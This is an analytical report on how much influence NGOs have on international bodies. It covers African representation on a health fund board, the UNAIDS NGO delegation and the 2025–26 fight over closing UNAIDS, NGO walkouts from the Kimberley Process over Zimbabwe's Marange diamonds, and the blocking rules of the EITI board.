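They also argue that two seats are too few to represent 46 countries well. The seat for eastern and southern Africa covers South Africa, which wants to manufacture more of its own medicines, and South Sudan, which has no substantial pharmaceutical industry and is still trying to show that its ministries can manage grants. One board member has to take a single position for these two countries and twenty others.

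Some critics reply that Africans already have a voice through the Communities and NGO seats. This is partly true, since Padavatan works in South Africa and the alternate for the developing-country NGOs heads an organisation in Nigeria. But the African constituencies say that an NGO cannot represent a whole country. Governments have a legal duty to care for their people, and only they can pass health laws, regulate manufacturers or commit a national budget. The constituencies also reject the suggestion that the Eastern Mediterranean seat represents Africa because it includes North African states, saying that those countries have different epidemics and share the seat with the Middle East.

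The African constituencies are right that an NGO cannot commit a government, but a government might not represent everyone its policies affect. A health ministry may be a poor advocate for people whom its country's laws make criminals, and the Developed Country NGO Delegation has said that some countries are criminalising such groups again. Because government and NGO seats serve different purposes, the number of NGOs on the board is a poor argument against adding another African seat.

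The board could add that seat without weakening civil society. With eleven implementers, a motion would need eight votes in the group, so four could still block it. The three civil-society delegations would still need one ally to block a motion, while the African governments would need one instead of two. If the board instead gave Africa one of the three civil-society seats, the remaining two delegations would need two allies. In July 2026, several implementing-country constituencies argued for stronger country representation, and some called for a review of the board's composition.

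## What have NGOs achieved on the UNAIDS board without a vote?

NGOs on the UNAIDS board have changed the wording of many decisions, and in October 2026 they gained two places on the team that will plan the programme's restructuring. Only governments can vote, so the NGOs needed their agreement each time. Little of the wording they won obliges a government to do anything.

NGOs hold five of the board's 38 seats, one each for Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and North America. Under the terms of reference of the UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation (2020), each region also has an alternate, who usually becomes the main delegate when the current one's term ends. All ten delegates are volunteers, and their employers must release them for at least ten hours a week.

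The ECOSOC resolution that created the seats does not give NGOs "the right to take part in the formal decision-making process". The UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation has asked for full voting rights several times without success. *Engagement, Evidence and Impact* (2020), the delegation's review of its first 25 years, mentions legal advice that giving votes to anyone other than states would require a fundamental change to the UN Charter. The Global Fund is a Swiss foundation, so it could give NGOs votes without such a change.

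The lack of a vote mattered less while the board avoided voting. According to the review, the board held its first formal vote only shortly before 2020, and until then its members had negotiated each text. In such negotiations, an NGO delegate can propose or defend a sentence much as a government can, but only a government can refuse to accept the text.

### How the delegates influence a decision

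The delegation has a seat on the board's bureau, a small group that draws up agendas, coordinates papers and plans thematic sessions. This lets the delegation argue for a subject before most governments have seen the agenda. In 2026 the bureau also chose the members of a working group on the future of UNAIDS.

The delegation also presents a report to the board on a subject of its choice, such as stigma in 2010 or migration in 2018. The report is an agenda item and can include draft decisions, so governments may start negotiating from the NGOs' wording. NGO delegates also take part in the drafting room, where governments settle the final text.

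According to the UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation's *All Summary Bulletins* (2026), a large turnout of NGO observers at the June 2010 board meeting gave the NGO delegates more influence over the drafting. The board called there for greater efforts to meet the health needs of men who have sex with men and of transgender people. Iran dissociated itself from the decision but did not stop it.

The NGO delegates rely on friendly governments when others object. In June 2012, a minority of countries refused to support a right to justice for key populations, such as sex workers and people who inject drugs. Delegates and observers stood up together in protest while the incoming delegate for Africa reminded the board that these groups exist in every region. The NGOs still needed a government to insist on keeping the text.

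### From proposal to decision

The review credits the delegation with dozens of decisions. The texts it quotes show what the board agreed to but not who proposed it, so the evidence for the delegation's role comes mostly from the delegation itself.

One of the NGO delegation's oldest successes concerns the principles for all the board's work. In December 2006 the board adopted a list that included human rights and the "meaningful and measurable involvement of civil society". The delegation says it played a key role in this, and that in June 2009 it persuaded the board to add non-discrimination. UNAIDS's *Terms of Reference Working Group on the further transition and integration* (2026), a later board paper, includes all three principles, which confirms that the board adopted them but not that the delegation played a role.

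The same paper instructs the group planning the future of UNAIDS to follow these principles, so the NGOs could cite text from 2006 and 2009 in a dispute nobody had foreseen when it was written.

The delegation's role in the UN's 2016 meeting on HIV is harder to judge. In December 2013 the board invited the UN General Assembly to consider holding a high-level meeting on HIV after 2015. The delegation claimed in its bulletin that month that it and other civil-society groups had led the negotiations, so it did not invent the claim for its anniversary. The Assembly held the meeting in 2016, and its declaration named transgender people as a key population, which the 2011 declaration had not done.

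But the Assembly had held such meetings in 2001, 2006 and 2011, so it might well have held one in 2016 without the board's invitation. The delegation also complained afterwards that some organisations of key populations had been unable to take part.

In 2014 the delegation's annual report argued that intellectual property rules kept medicines from people with HIV. Governments were divided on the subject, and the report led to intense negotiations in both the main meeting and the drafting room. The board then asked UNAIDS to work more closely with the World Trade Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization, and to develop further ways of reducing prices. These requests created work for UNAIDS staff but required nothing of governments or patent-owning companies. The subject came before the board again in 2016.

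In June 2025 the board considered a plan to reduce the UNAIDS secretariat to four functions: leadership, convening, accountability and community engagement. In Frontline AIDS's *A critical time for UNAIDS*, a member of the NGO delegation wrote that the NGOs were concerned because the plan did not explicitly include rights and inequalities. The delegate wrote that the NGOs had "secured" a decision to integrate action on inequalities across all four functions.

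The board's paper of February 2026 quotes a decision in almost the same words. The decision does not mention rights directly, but recalls the board's guiding principles, which include human rights. So the NGOs got most of what they wanted in the text, although inequality did not become a function with its own staff or budget.

### What the wording leaves out

Many of the decisions that the delegation counts as successes include qualifiers that let governments avoid acting on them. A 2015 decision on people who use drugs supports policies based on evidence and human rights, but only "in line with national contexts", so a government that imprisons people for using drugs could accept it without changing its policy. A 2018 decision on migrants applies "in accordance with national law, context and priorities".

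Such phrases may be necessary for 22 governments to agree. In December 2010, the final version of the UNAIDS strategy no longer contained the word "criminalization", although it still addressed the removal of punitive laws. The NGO delegation supported the strategy anyway. Because the delegation had no vote, rejecting the strategy would probably have gained the NGOs little.

The delegation may have had more practical effect on the UN agencies that sit beside it. In 2012 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime planned to merge its HIV programme into a division on substance misuse. The delegation opposed this, with support from some governments, other UN agencies and the UNAIDS secretariat. The office kept the programme, and in February 2013 it set up a civil-society group on drug use and HIV, which it was still funding in 2020. An agency can change its own plans without waiting for a treaty or a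 national law, so persuasion may work better on agencies than on governments.

The review's history is not always reliable. According to the review, the delegation and a network of sex workers persuaded UNAIDS to revise a draft guidance note on HIV and sex work, and the final note dates from 2007. But the review also describes the delegation in 2008 as still asking for a sex work policy that UNAIDS had promised but not delivered. Either the note and the policy were separate documents or one of the dates is wrong.

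### How far to trust the delegation's survey

The review included a survey of people in community groups and NGOs with direct experience of the delegation. Of the 50 who replied, 64% thought the delegation had made a "major difference" to the board, and 28% thought "some difference".

The survey is weak evidence of influence because many of the respondents were insiders. Fifteen were current or former delegates, who were rating their own work. Others had contributed to the delegation's reports or belonged to its advisory groups. Seven said they had not been involved with the delegation, although the survey was meant for people with direct experience of it. People who thought the delegation was useless also had less reason to respond.

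The survey did not include governments, whose decisions the delegation tries to change. The review's 17 interviews only partly make up for this, because nine were with former delegates and only one was with a government official, from Switzerland.

The delegation also stood to benefit from a favourable conclusion, because it used its review to ask the board to recognise its effectiveness as "best practice" and to urge full funding for its support office.

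Goodwill would tend to raise every rating, so the differences between the answers are more informative than the overall score. While 84% of respondents said the delegation made a major contribution to drawing attention to neglected issues, only 63% said the same about making the board more effective and accountable. This suggests that the delegation is better at raising issues with the board than at holding it to account.

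A better test would compare every proposal the delegation made over several years, including those that failed, with the text the board adopted. The review recommended better ways to measure civil society's impact on the board.

Independent evaluators examined the NGO delegation in 2007 and 2012, and the board received the results both times. The delegation credits the evaluations with changes in how it recruits, what it expects of new members and how it communicates. In 2007, the board recommended setting up an independent office to support the delegates. The evaluations helped make the delegation more professional, but these changes do not show how often the delegation changed a decision.

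### Who approves the delegates and pays for their office

The board must approve each new delegate, so governments could in principle keep out a critic. A 2023 nomination shows how the procedure normally works. In November 2022 the delegate from the Indian Drug Users Forum resigned, leaving the Asia and the Pacific seat vacant. According to UNAIDS's *Composition of the PCB NGO Delegation* (2023), the NGOs advertised the seat, interviewed three candidates and chose Sonal Giani of the International Planned Parenthood Federation. The board approved her between meetings, and the paper records no objection.

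This suggests approval was a formality, but one uncontested case cannot show what would happen if a powerful government disliked a nominee. The choice also replaced an organisation of drug users with a large international federation, which may have more staff to support a delegate but is further from the affected community.

In 2020 the delegation reported that some governments, which it did not name, had gone further and threatened the seats by calling for a review of the ECOSOC resolutions that created them.

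The UNAIDS secretariat pays for the delegation's support office, which arranges travel, maintains documents, helps with policy analysis and organises consultations. An NGO hosts the office under a two-year contract, and the office has moved from Amsterdam to Toronto to Bangkok. The secretariat also paid for a rewrite of the delegation's terms of reference in 2007 and 2008 and had a representative on the committee that guided the drafting.

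The secretariat thus finances an office that helps NGOs to scrutinise it. Even so, in 2018, after allegations of sexual harassment and abuse at UNAIDS, the delegates demanded a "zero tolerance" approach throughout the organisation, and two of them joined the board's working group on the matter. But ten volunteers in different countries would struggle to read the papers and agree on a position without the office, and the office's funding depends on a secretariat that has been shrinking.

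### The dispute over closing UNAIDS

The delegation's hardest recent test began in September 2025, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026 and moving its expertise to other UN bodies. Closure would have abolished the board on which the NGOs sat, so the delegates had an interest of their own in the outcome as well as their concern for people with HIV.

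NGOs responded quickly to the proposal to close UNAIDS. On 24 September, the UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation's *With the HIV response in crisis, UNAIDS must not be sunset* (2025) invited other organisations to join its opposition. It called closure "profoundly dangerous and premature" and urged every government on the board to oppose it, according to DevelopmentAid's *UNAIDS’ future in doubt as UN and agency diverge on closure plans*. More than 1,000 NGOs and several countries objected to the proposal, according to EATG's *UNAIDS board launches new process for transition amid sunset calls* (2025).

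The bureau discussed the proposal on 22 September. In a statement three days later, UNAIDS (2025) reported that the bureau considered the proposal non-binding and had put the matter on the agenda of a special board session on 8 October. As a bureau member, the delegation could have pressed for this, but the statement does not record what each member argued.

At the special session, three NGOs that work on drug policy and harm reduction spoke jointly against closing UNAIDS (IDPC, *Joint statement on the proposed sunsetting of UNAIDS*, 2025). The board reaffirmed its own plan for a gradual transition.

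The delegation kept lobbying in December, when the board met in Brasília. According to the UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation's *Summary Bulletin PCB Meeting 57* (2026), delegates met governments separately and warned Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed about a rushed closure. The board set up a working group to plan the transition and gave it until October 2026. Ravelo's *UNAIDS board launches new process for transition amid sunset calls* describes the deadline as a compromise between members who wanted a decision in June and others who feared moving too fast.

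The working group had two facilitators and twelve members, at least two of whom had to come from civil society. They sat as individual experts and did not represent the delegation. But the board told the group to propose a form of governance that preserved the role of communities and civil society, which protected the principle of NGO participation whatever happened to UNAIDS.

The group's interim report, due in June 2026, rejected closing UNAIDS by the end of the year, according to a note the patient group EATG added below its copy of a UNAIDS press release. The report instead offered several options, including a smaller secretariat and a merger. The delegation then collected endorsements for its position, which it planned to present at a consultation in September (UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation's *Stand with communities*).

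On 26 October 2026 the board decided to restructure UNAIDS rather than close it, a decision allAfrica (2026) described as unanimous. According to Radio Generation's *UNAIDS board rules out shutdown, pledges continued HIV support*, the board also kept its existing form of governance, which includes the NGO seats.

### What else saved UNAIDS

The board had strong reasons of its own to reject the proposal. In June 2025 it had approved a plan that would cut the secretariat to less than half its staff and might close it in 2030, according to Devex's *UNAIDS faces uncertain future amid UN reform push*. ECOSOC had noted the board's decisions by consensus in July. Guterres's proposal, made two months later, would have overridden a timetable governments had just agreed to.

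African governments warned at the October 2025 session that the proposal could undermine the bodies that oversee UNAIDS, as Devex reported, and that going faster could further disrupt a fragile HIV response. These governments had votes, unlike the NGOs, and their objection did not depend on anything the NGOs said.

Countries where UNAIDS works wanted it to stay, as did activists. Algeria promised $40,000 for the UNAIDS office in Algiers in 2027 and provides the premises free of charge. Brazil, China, South Africa and several others have also contributed, though all these sums may be small.

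The UNAIDS secretariat, whose own future was at stake, campaigned alongside the NGOs and gathered statements against closure on its website under the delegation's slogan. This probably helped the delegation reach more people, but it makes the NGOs' influence harder to separate from that of UNAIDS, which funds their office.

The opponents of closure didn't get everything they wanted either. The secretariat had already shrunk from 608 employees to 294, according to UA.News' *UNAIDS board rejects winding down programme, backs transformation*, which relayed a Health Policy Watch report. The working group proposed moving technical work to the UN agencies that sponsor the programme, which is part of what Guterres had sought.

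The delegation therefore probably strengthened a coalition that might have kept UNAIDS open without the delegation's help. It helped make closure politically difficult, but there is no evidence that it changed any government's position.

Its influence is easier to see in the terms of the restructuring. The board told the executive director to set up a transition team from the secretariat, the UN agencies and two community representatives whom the NGO delegation would nominate. By contrast, the bureau had selected the working group's civil-society members as individual experts. The transition team's reported membership includes no governments, so the NGOs will help draft the plan before governments negotiate over it.

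The team must consult the countries where UNAIDS works and then send the board a fully costed plan. Governments on the board can still reject or rewrite the plan, and the team's other members, who come from the UN, may outnumber the two nominees. But the nominees will help work out which jobs, country offices and community programmes the money can support. In past decisions, the NGOs often secured a sentence about communities but had no say over the related budget.

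The board's restructuring plan still needed approval from ECOSOC, which was due to decide in November 2026 under the United Nations timetable. The programme is also losing Winnie Byanyima, the director who campaigned for its survival. She will leave on 31 December, and the UN Secretary-General will appoint an interim head while the board starts looking for a successor, according to The Rio Times' *Global HIV Chief to Chair London Institute* (2026). In 2008 and 2019, the NGO delegation successfully pressed for civil-society representatives on the search committee for a new director.

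## Why did NGOs walk out of the Kimberley Process, and what changed?

NGOs walked out of a Kimberley Process meeting in June 2011 to protest a plan to let Zimbabwe export diamonds from fields where soldiers had killed miners. They boycotted the next plenary and the 2016 chairmanship, and two of the NGOs that had helped found the scheme left it altogether. None of these actions stopped the exports or changed the definition of a conflict diamond. NGOs are observers in the Kimberley Process, so governments could keep making decisions without them.

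### How the governments decide

Under the Kimberley Process, governments set up their own controls and issue the certificates. National or regional law makes the scheme binding. In the European Union, for example, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) bans the import of rough diamonds without a valid certificate.

The Kimberley Process's *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003) require consensus among all participating governments present, so one formal objection blocks a decision. The table compares the rights of governments and observers under these rules and the scheme's core document. The plenary updated the rules in 2021, so some details may have changed.

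| Right | Participating government | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Speak in plenary | Yes | Yes |
| Suggest an agenda item | Yes | Yes |
| Submit proposals and amendments | Yes | Yes |
| Propose a change to the core document | Yes | No |
| Request a special session | Yes | No |
| Count towards the quorum | Yes | No |
| Chair the scheme | Yes | No |
| Stop a decision by objecting | Yes | No |

The World Diamond Council, the industry's body, says observers also take part in all the working groups and committees. The Kimberley Process' *Working Groups* lists the council and the NGOs' coalition alongside sixteen governments on the committee on rules and procedures. Russia chairs that committee, and Zimbabwe is a member.

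In 2013 the World Diamond Council, the industry observer, began running and paying for the scheme's administrative support, which made the governments partly dependent on it. The NGO observers have had no similar support to withhold.

An observer seat can also limit an NGO's ability to put pressure on governments. The core document asks observers to "make every effort to observe strict confidentiality" about disputes over a country's compliance. An NGO that learns in a working group that a government is breaking the rules is therefore expected to keep quiet in public, although publicity may be its only means of pressure.

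The plenary may revoke an observer's invitation at any time. It also admits new observers, as the Kimberley Process' *Admission of new Participants* explains. Because it decides by consensus, one government could probably block either decision. An organisation that gives up its own observer status may therefore find it hard to get back.

### What the definition leaves out

The Kimberley Process core document defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that "rebel movements or their allies" use to finance conflict "aimed at undermining legitimate governments", and it refers to UN resolutions on such conflicts. If a government army kills miners and its commanders profit from the diamonds, the stones do not meet this definition because the army is not a rebel movement.

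The definition's wording reflects the wars that led to the scheme. The UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on rebel movements in Angola and Sierra Leone, and on the government of Liberia. Liberia's government was therefore part of the problem even then, but the definition covers a government only if it is an ally of rebels. The core document also says that participants should fully respect state sovereignty.

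The Kimberley Process imposed an embargo on the Central African Republic's rough diamonds in 2013, after a coalition of rebel groups called the Seleka overthrew the government. This case fit the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds. The scheme lifted the embargo only in 2024, according to IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*.

The Kimberley Process can still consider violence by state forces indirectly, because every participant must meet minimum standards for controlling its diamonds, and an area full of soldiers and smugglers is unlikely to meet them. It could act on Zimbabwe only because the dispute was formally about those standards.

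### The dispute over Marange

The Zimbabwean army seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008 and killed around 200 miners, according to Global Witness, an NGO that had campaigned against conflict diamonds since 1998. Investigators found gross human rights abuses there in 2009. That November, the Kimberley Process suspended exports from Marange and agreed with Zimbabwe on a plan to bring the country back into line with the scheme's minimum standards.

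The suspension temporarily made the consensus rule useful to the NGOs, because governments that opposed exports could block their resumption even though the NGOs could not. When governments met in Tel Aviv in 2010, they could not agree on whether exports should resume, so the suspension stayed in place. Global Witness reported that the NGOs' coalition called this the "least bad" outcome and complained that Zimbabwe had made almost no progress on important parts of the plan.

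A year later the NGOs expected this protection to fail. Governments met in Kinshasa, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, from 20 to 24 June 2011 and considered a draft agreement on Marange. Most delegations seemed to the NGOs to want a face-saving way out, according to *The Kimberley Process Derails Over Zimbabwe* (2011), an article in the NGO newsletter Other Facets. The trade magazine JCK reported that the NGOs wanted any agreement to deal with soldiers' involvement in mining, smuggling and beatings by the security forces. They also objected that the draft did not protect the Zimbabwean NGOs trying to monitor the fields.

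On Thursday 23 June the coalition walked out and declared no confidence in the scheme. Other Facets described the walkout as the first by civil society in the scheme's history and the no-confidence vote as unanimous. The vote had no formal effect, since observers cannot remove a chair or suspend a meeting.

In its statement, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition (2011) criticised the scheme as a whole as well as Zimbabwe. It said that the scheme could not hold rule-breakers to account, did not stop diamonds from fuelling violence and gave consumers no guarantee that their diamonds were clean. It also complained that Zimbabwe's minister had disrespected other members and that the rest had stayed silent.

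Late the same day the chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said Zimbabwe could sell diamonds from two Marange mines once two monitors had visited and signed off. Bulawayo24's *'Western sponsored NGOs' protest against Zimbabwe diamond ban lifting* (2011) presents the walkout as a response to this announcement. But the complaints VOA Zimbabwe quotes are about the draft agreement, so the NGOs may have decided to leave before he spoke.

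The chair's authority to make the announcement was doubtful because the governments had not reached a consensus on Zimbabwe. Under the core document, a chair who lacks consensus is to hold consultations and has no power to decide alone. A government's right to object is weaker if the chair can act despite the objection.

The NGOs almost certainly walked out in June 2011, although a later Global Witness press release gives June 2010. The coalition's statement is dated 23 June 2011 and names Kinshasa, and Global Witness (2011) wrote on 27 June that it had walked out "last week".

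A researcher for Partnership Africa Canada, one of the coalition's leading members, stressed that the NGOs were not abandoning the scheme by leaving the meeting, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil Society Walks Out of Kimberley Process Meeting*. The coalition then boycotted the plenary in Kinshasa in October and November 2011, but the plenary could still meet because only governments count towards the one-third quorum. By early December the Kimberley Process had authorised exports by two companies in Marange.

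### The case for letting Zimbabwe export

Zimbabwe accused its critics of racism. Many African governments and people in the industry also felt that the scheme held Zimbabwe to a different standard from other members and that the demanding conditions were politically motivated. This complaint was so common that the NGOs' own newsletter answered it, according to Africa Portal's *Other Facets no 35*.

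The complaint had some basis in the definition of conflict diamonds. A government could reasonably say that it had joined a scheme against rebel finance, and that the NGOs were trying to turn the scheme into a human rights body without amending its text. But Zimbabwe had also accepted the minimum standards and a plan for meeting them, so the NGOs could demand that it keep those promises without claiming that its stones were conflict diamonds.

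Some of the critics lived in diamond-producing countries. Around the time of the boycott, the coalition listed thirteen member organisations, eight of them in Africa, including one in Zimbabwe. Brownell of Green Advocates, a Liberian, spoke for the coalition when it announced the vote of no confidence. The members' locations do not show who funded them.

### Why Global Witness and IMPACT left

Global Witness gave up its observer status in the Kimberley Process in December 2011. It said the scheme had failed to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, to act seriously against Venezuela's repeated breaches of the rules, and to stop diamonds from fuelling corruption and violence in Zimbabwe. Its co-founder Charmian Gooch called the scheme "an accomplice to diamond laundering" because certificates allowed dirty stones to mix with clean ones.

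Global Witness also feared that hardliners in Zimbabwe's ruling party would use diamond money to intimidate voters in the next election. It cited newspaper reports that the country's intelligence service received such money outside the official budget. The Kimberley certificate was designed to stop diamonds from financing rebels, so it could not prevent this when the suspected beneficiaries were part of the state.

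Partnership Africa Canada stayed for another six years and changed its name to IMPACT. In 2016 the coalition held a second boycott, this time of the United Arab Emirates' chairmanship. IMPACT's *Founding civil society member announces it is leaving Kimberley Process* (2017) attributes the boycott to lax trading practices that had let conflict diamonds into the legitimate supply chain.

When the scheme began its five-yearly review of its rules, the coalition asked for a wider definition of conflict diamonds and stronger national controls. In 2016, IMPACT had found that diamonds from the Central African Republic were reaching the legitimate trade through Cameroon despite the embargo, which was a failure even under the scheme's narrow definition.

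IMPACT announced its withdrawal on 14 December 2017, at the end of the plenary in Brisbane, because the review had not made enough progress on any of the reforms. Joanne Lebert, its executive director, told the members that consumers were "being sold something that is not real". She also complained of personal attacks on civil-society members and attempts to undermine the coalition's independence.

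Both organisations said that, despite the scheme, consumers could not be sure where their diamonds came from. The best argument for leaving a body on which an NGO has no vote is that staying may help give buyers confidence in a scheme the NGO no longer trusts. If the NGO cannot change decisions, its main contribution may be respectability, which it can withdraw by leaving.

### Why the others stayed

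The remaining members shared most of these criticisms. IPIS, a Belgian research organisation in the coalition, said after the Brisbane plenary that it was deeply concerned about hostility towards civil society. It decided to consult the other members and assess how much leverage it still had before deciding on its position.

Nine member organisations of the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, from Africa and Europe, met in Antwerp in February 2018. The Coalition (2018) said that governments and industry had largely ignored its concerns, but that its main task was still to defend communities affected by diamond mining. It hoped that the European Union, which held the chair that year, would press for a wider definition of conflict diamonds and protect the NGOs' place in the scheme.

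The seat gave these organisations access to people they wanted to influence. During the week in Antwerp they spoke with the scheme's chair and the president of the World Diamond Council. This access probably mattered more to small NGOs in mining countries than to Global Witness, which could publish an investigation in London and expect newspapers to report it.

The NGOs that left could also help those that stayed. Global Witness promised to keep working with the coalition on reform of the diamond sector, and IMPACT said it would help members who wanted better controls. In principle, an outside group can say in public what an observer has to keep confidential. But the remaining NGOs would need enough influence to make use of that public pressure, and the coalition had just lost two of its best-known members.

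### What the exits changed

The exits had no clear effect on exports. Several months passed between the chair's announcement in June 2011 and the authorisation that Global Witness criticised in December, so the walkout may have contributed to a delay. Disagreement among governments is a more likely cause, since it had already blocked an agreement in 2010, before any NGO walked out.

The exits did not change the central rules either. The Kimberley Process still defines conflict diamonds by reference to rebel movements. The 2016 boycott did not keep Ahmed bin Sulayem, who chaired the scheme that year for the United Arab Emirates, from chairing it again in 2024 and 2025, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تُطلق أول شهادة ذكية للماس الخام* (2026).

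The NGOs' clearest gain was publicity. News outlets covered the 2011 walkout, and delegates at the UN General Assembly expressed concern about losing Global Witness, a major civil-society partner. But the delegates did not accept that the scheme had failed. The United Nations' *General Assembly Speakers Praise Kimberly Process* reports that they called it "too important to fail" and praised it for reducing the trade in conflict diamonds.

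The industry gave a similar answer. The World Diamond Council regretted the departure of Global Witness but insisted that the scheme was "effective and does have teeth", according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme*. Neither reply addressed the main complaint, because a scheme can reduce the trade that finances rebels and still certify diamonds that enrich an abusive army.

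Governments and traders could respond this way because the certificate did not depend on NGO approval. After Global Witness left, the law still required importers in Antwerp to have a certificate, and certificates from Zimbabwe were as valid as before. A withdrawal could hurt the scheme only indirectly, for instance if jewellers or their customers stopped trusting it.

The effect on the coalition's capacity is harder to measure. After IMPACT left, the members unanimously chose the Zimbabwe Environmental Law Association, from the country at the centre of the 2011 dispute, as coordinator. The coalition had listed thirteen members in 2011 and nine attended the Antwerp meeting, but these figures do not prove that it shrank, because some members may have missed the meeting.

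### From certificates to company checks

Global Witness wanted companies to take over part of the job that the certificate was failing to do. It proposed that governments legally require companies to investigate their own supply chains, submit to independent audits and publish the results regularly. This approach, known as due diligence, makes the seller of a diamond responsible for finding out where it came from, so abuses by an army count as much as abuses by rebels.

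The industry has moved some way in this direction. Since the scheme's early years, traders have been able to join a voluntary system of warranties, in which sellers guarantee on the invoice that their stones are not conflict diamonds. In 2019, governments failed to agree on a new definition but endorsed an updated version of the system, according to Rapaport, a diamond trade publication. In 2021, the scheme adopted a declaration on responsible sourcing that recognised many problems beyond rebel finance.

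There is little evidence that the exits caused this change. The warranties are older than the walkout, and buyers' worries or new laws could have pushed companies in the same direction. By November 2025 the coalition said that the declaration had not changed how the scheme works. It thanked a working group for preparing a guide to applying the sourcing principles, but complained that some participants wanted to limit civil society's role in this.

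The United Arab Emirates, whose government the NGOs once boycotted, issued its first digital Kimberley Process certificate for a shipment in 2026, alongside the compulsory paper one. Al Bayan reports that, after further development, the digital version could link a shipment to independently verified data about its origin. This might help catch smuggling of the kind IMPACT found in Cameroon, but it would not keep diamonds from violent mines out of the trade if the rules don't cover that violence.

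### The failure in Dubai

The NGOs that stayed came closest to a wider definition in 2025. That May, the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents fifteen countries, proposed wording that would have covered more than rebel groups but not state armed forces. IDEX Online's *Sunk* reports that the coalition sided with Western governments against the proposal. The coalition's coordinator, Jaff Bamenjo, said that African countries, Russia and their allies were unwilling to include state forces.

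The plenary met in Dubai in November and failed to agree after five days. In its closing remarks, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition said that its phrase "systematic or widespread violence" had seemed close to consensus after more than eight years of effort. It gave much of the credit to Kele Mafole of the World Diamond Council, who had led the subgroup on the text.

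Part of this claim has independent support. The EEAS used the same phrase a few days later when it explained what the European Union had wanted the definition to cover. This shows that an important government participant was using the phrase, though not that the NGOs thought of it first. The question of whose violence counted remained unresolved.

Participants disagreed about whom to blame. In *Closing Remarks by KP Chair*, Bin Sulayem (2025) said that 30 participants had supported the change and only four at the ministerial meeting had refused. He accused countries that had grown rich from the diamond trade of denying Africa a victory. The coalition replied to such accounts in its own remarks, saying that no single group had blocked progress and that "vetoes came from all sides".

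Both descriptions can be true. Four governments could block a text that left out state forces, and others would have blocked one that included them. Bin Sulayem's 30 supporters were only about half of the scheme's participants, but even a much larger group would have failed under the consensus rule. A majority vote might well have produced the version that the coalition opposed.

The World Diamond Council argued that some participants had asked for something the scheme could not deliver. Parker reported the Council's view that the Kimberley Process is not a political or security body and cannot interfere in states' sovereign decisions. Many African producers also feared that a definition covering state forces would politicise the scheme.

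The NGOs faced a difficult choice over the narrower text. It could have covered some armed groups that the present definition misses, and mining communities had waited many years for any improvement. But it would have left out the kind of violence that caused the Marange dispute, and governments might have treated the matter as closed. The coalition's position was consistent with its earlier demands, although the Western governments' objections stopped the text.

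The coalition also doubted that a new definition would achieve much by itself. Someone would still have to decide that particular diamonds met it, and the coalition expected governments to veto any such decision. The 2003 rules require consensus, which includes the accused government if it is present. The coalition said the embargo on the Central African Republic had fuelled smuggling and violence because it lacked strong accompanying measures.

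Monitoring has similar limits. A review mission needs the consent of the host country, and the coalition said some countries had gone ten to fifteen years without one. It described many of the visits that did take place as box-ticking exercises that ignored corruption and environmental damage.

Governments can block discussion of a subject as well as decisions on it. The EEAS complained that the scheme had been unable to discuss how Russian diamonds, about a third of world production, were funding the war against Ukraine. An observer may suggest an agenda item, but the plenary has to adopt the agenda, so a single government can probably remove the item.

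The chair's closing remarks also showed how exposed an observer can be to public criticism. Bin Sulayem spent part of them on a complaint from Letšeng Diamonds, a mining company in Lesotho, about a video the coalition had shown at a meeting in May. The company said the coalition had not consulted officials, Letšeng's managers or elected village representatives. NGOs should meet the standard of accuracy he demanded, but he repeated one company's criticism of them to the whole membership in a speech that also dealt with the governments' failure to agree.

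### The New Delhi plenary

Governments returned to the definition in New Delhi on 30 November 2026, under India's chairmanship. More than 300 delegates attended from 49 countries, the European Union, industry and civil society, according to ANI's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026). India said it wanted an agreed communiqué and continuity for the secretariat.

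Ronnie VanderLinden, president of the World Diamond Council, urged the governments to settle the matter that week. "We need a decision on two words," he said, as IDEX Online reported. Earlier attempts to agree on a new definition had failed in 2019 and 2025, and in 2022 Edward Asscher, then the council's president, had told delegates that failure was "not an option". The industry has wanted a new definition for years, but as an observer it has had no more power than the NGOs to force one through.

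The meeting was due to end on 4 December, according to IANS's *India bolsters ties with diamond-producing countries* (2026), and no decision on the definition had been reported by that day. Any government at the meeting could block a text that covered state forces. The coalition could criticise a text that left those forces out, but it would need a government to block it.

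## What happens where civil society can block a decision?

Two well-known bodies give civil society a collective veto, but NGOs have gained less from it than one would expect from the rules. On the board of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which sets disclosure rules for oil, gas and mining revenue, the five civil-society members can stop any motion that comes to a vote if four of them oppose it. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber, divides its members into three chambers, and a motion fails if half the votes in any one chamber go against it.

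No single NGO can block a decision in this way on either body. There is no record of civil society voting down a motion in the main disputes at EITI. Sometimes its members disagreed with one another, and at other times they wanted the board to act, which a veto cannot make it do.

### How the EITI board votes

A country that joins EITI sets up a national committee of officials, companies and civil society. The country must publish regular reports and undergo an assessment called validation. Under the articles of association in EITI (2023), the international board has 21 members with one vote each: a chair, nine members for countries, six for companies and five for civil society. Up to three of the nine country members should come from supporting countries, which back the initiative. The rest come from implementing countries, which must follow its disclosure rules.

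The board first tries to reach consensus. If the chair decides that a vote is necessary, a motion needs 13 votes in favour, including at least a third of the members from each constituency. At least two of the five civil-society members must therefore vote yes, so four can block a motion by refusing to support it.

The table shows the same calculation for the other constituencies if everyone attends and six of the country members represent implementing countries.

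| Group | Members | Yes votes needed | Refusals that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Companies | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| All countries | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Implementing countries | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Whole board | 21 | 13 | 9 |

To overcome civil society's veto, a motion's supporters have to win over two of the five civil-society members. The remaining three would then need six allies from elsewhere on the board to reach nine refusals.

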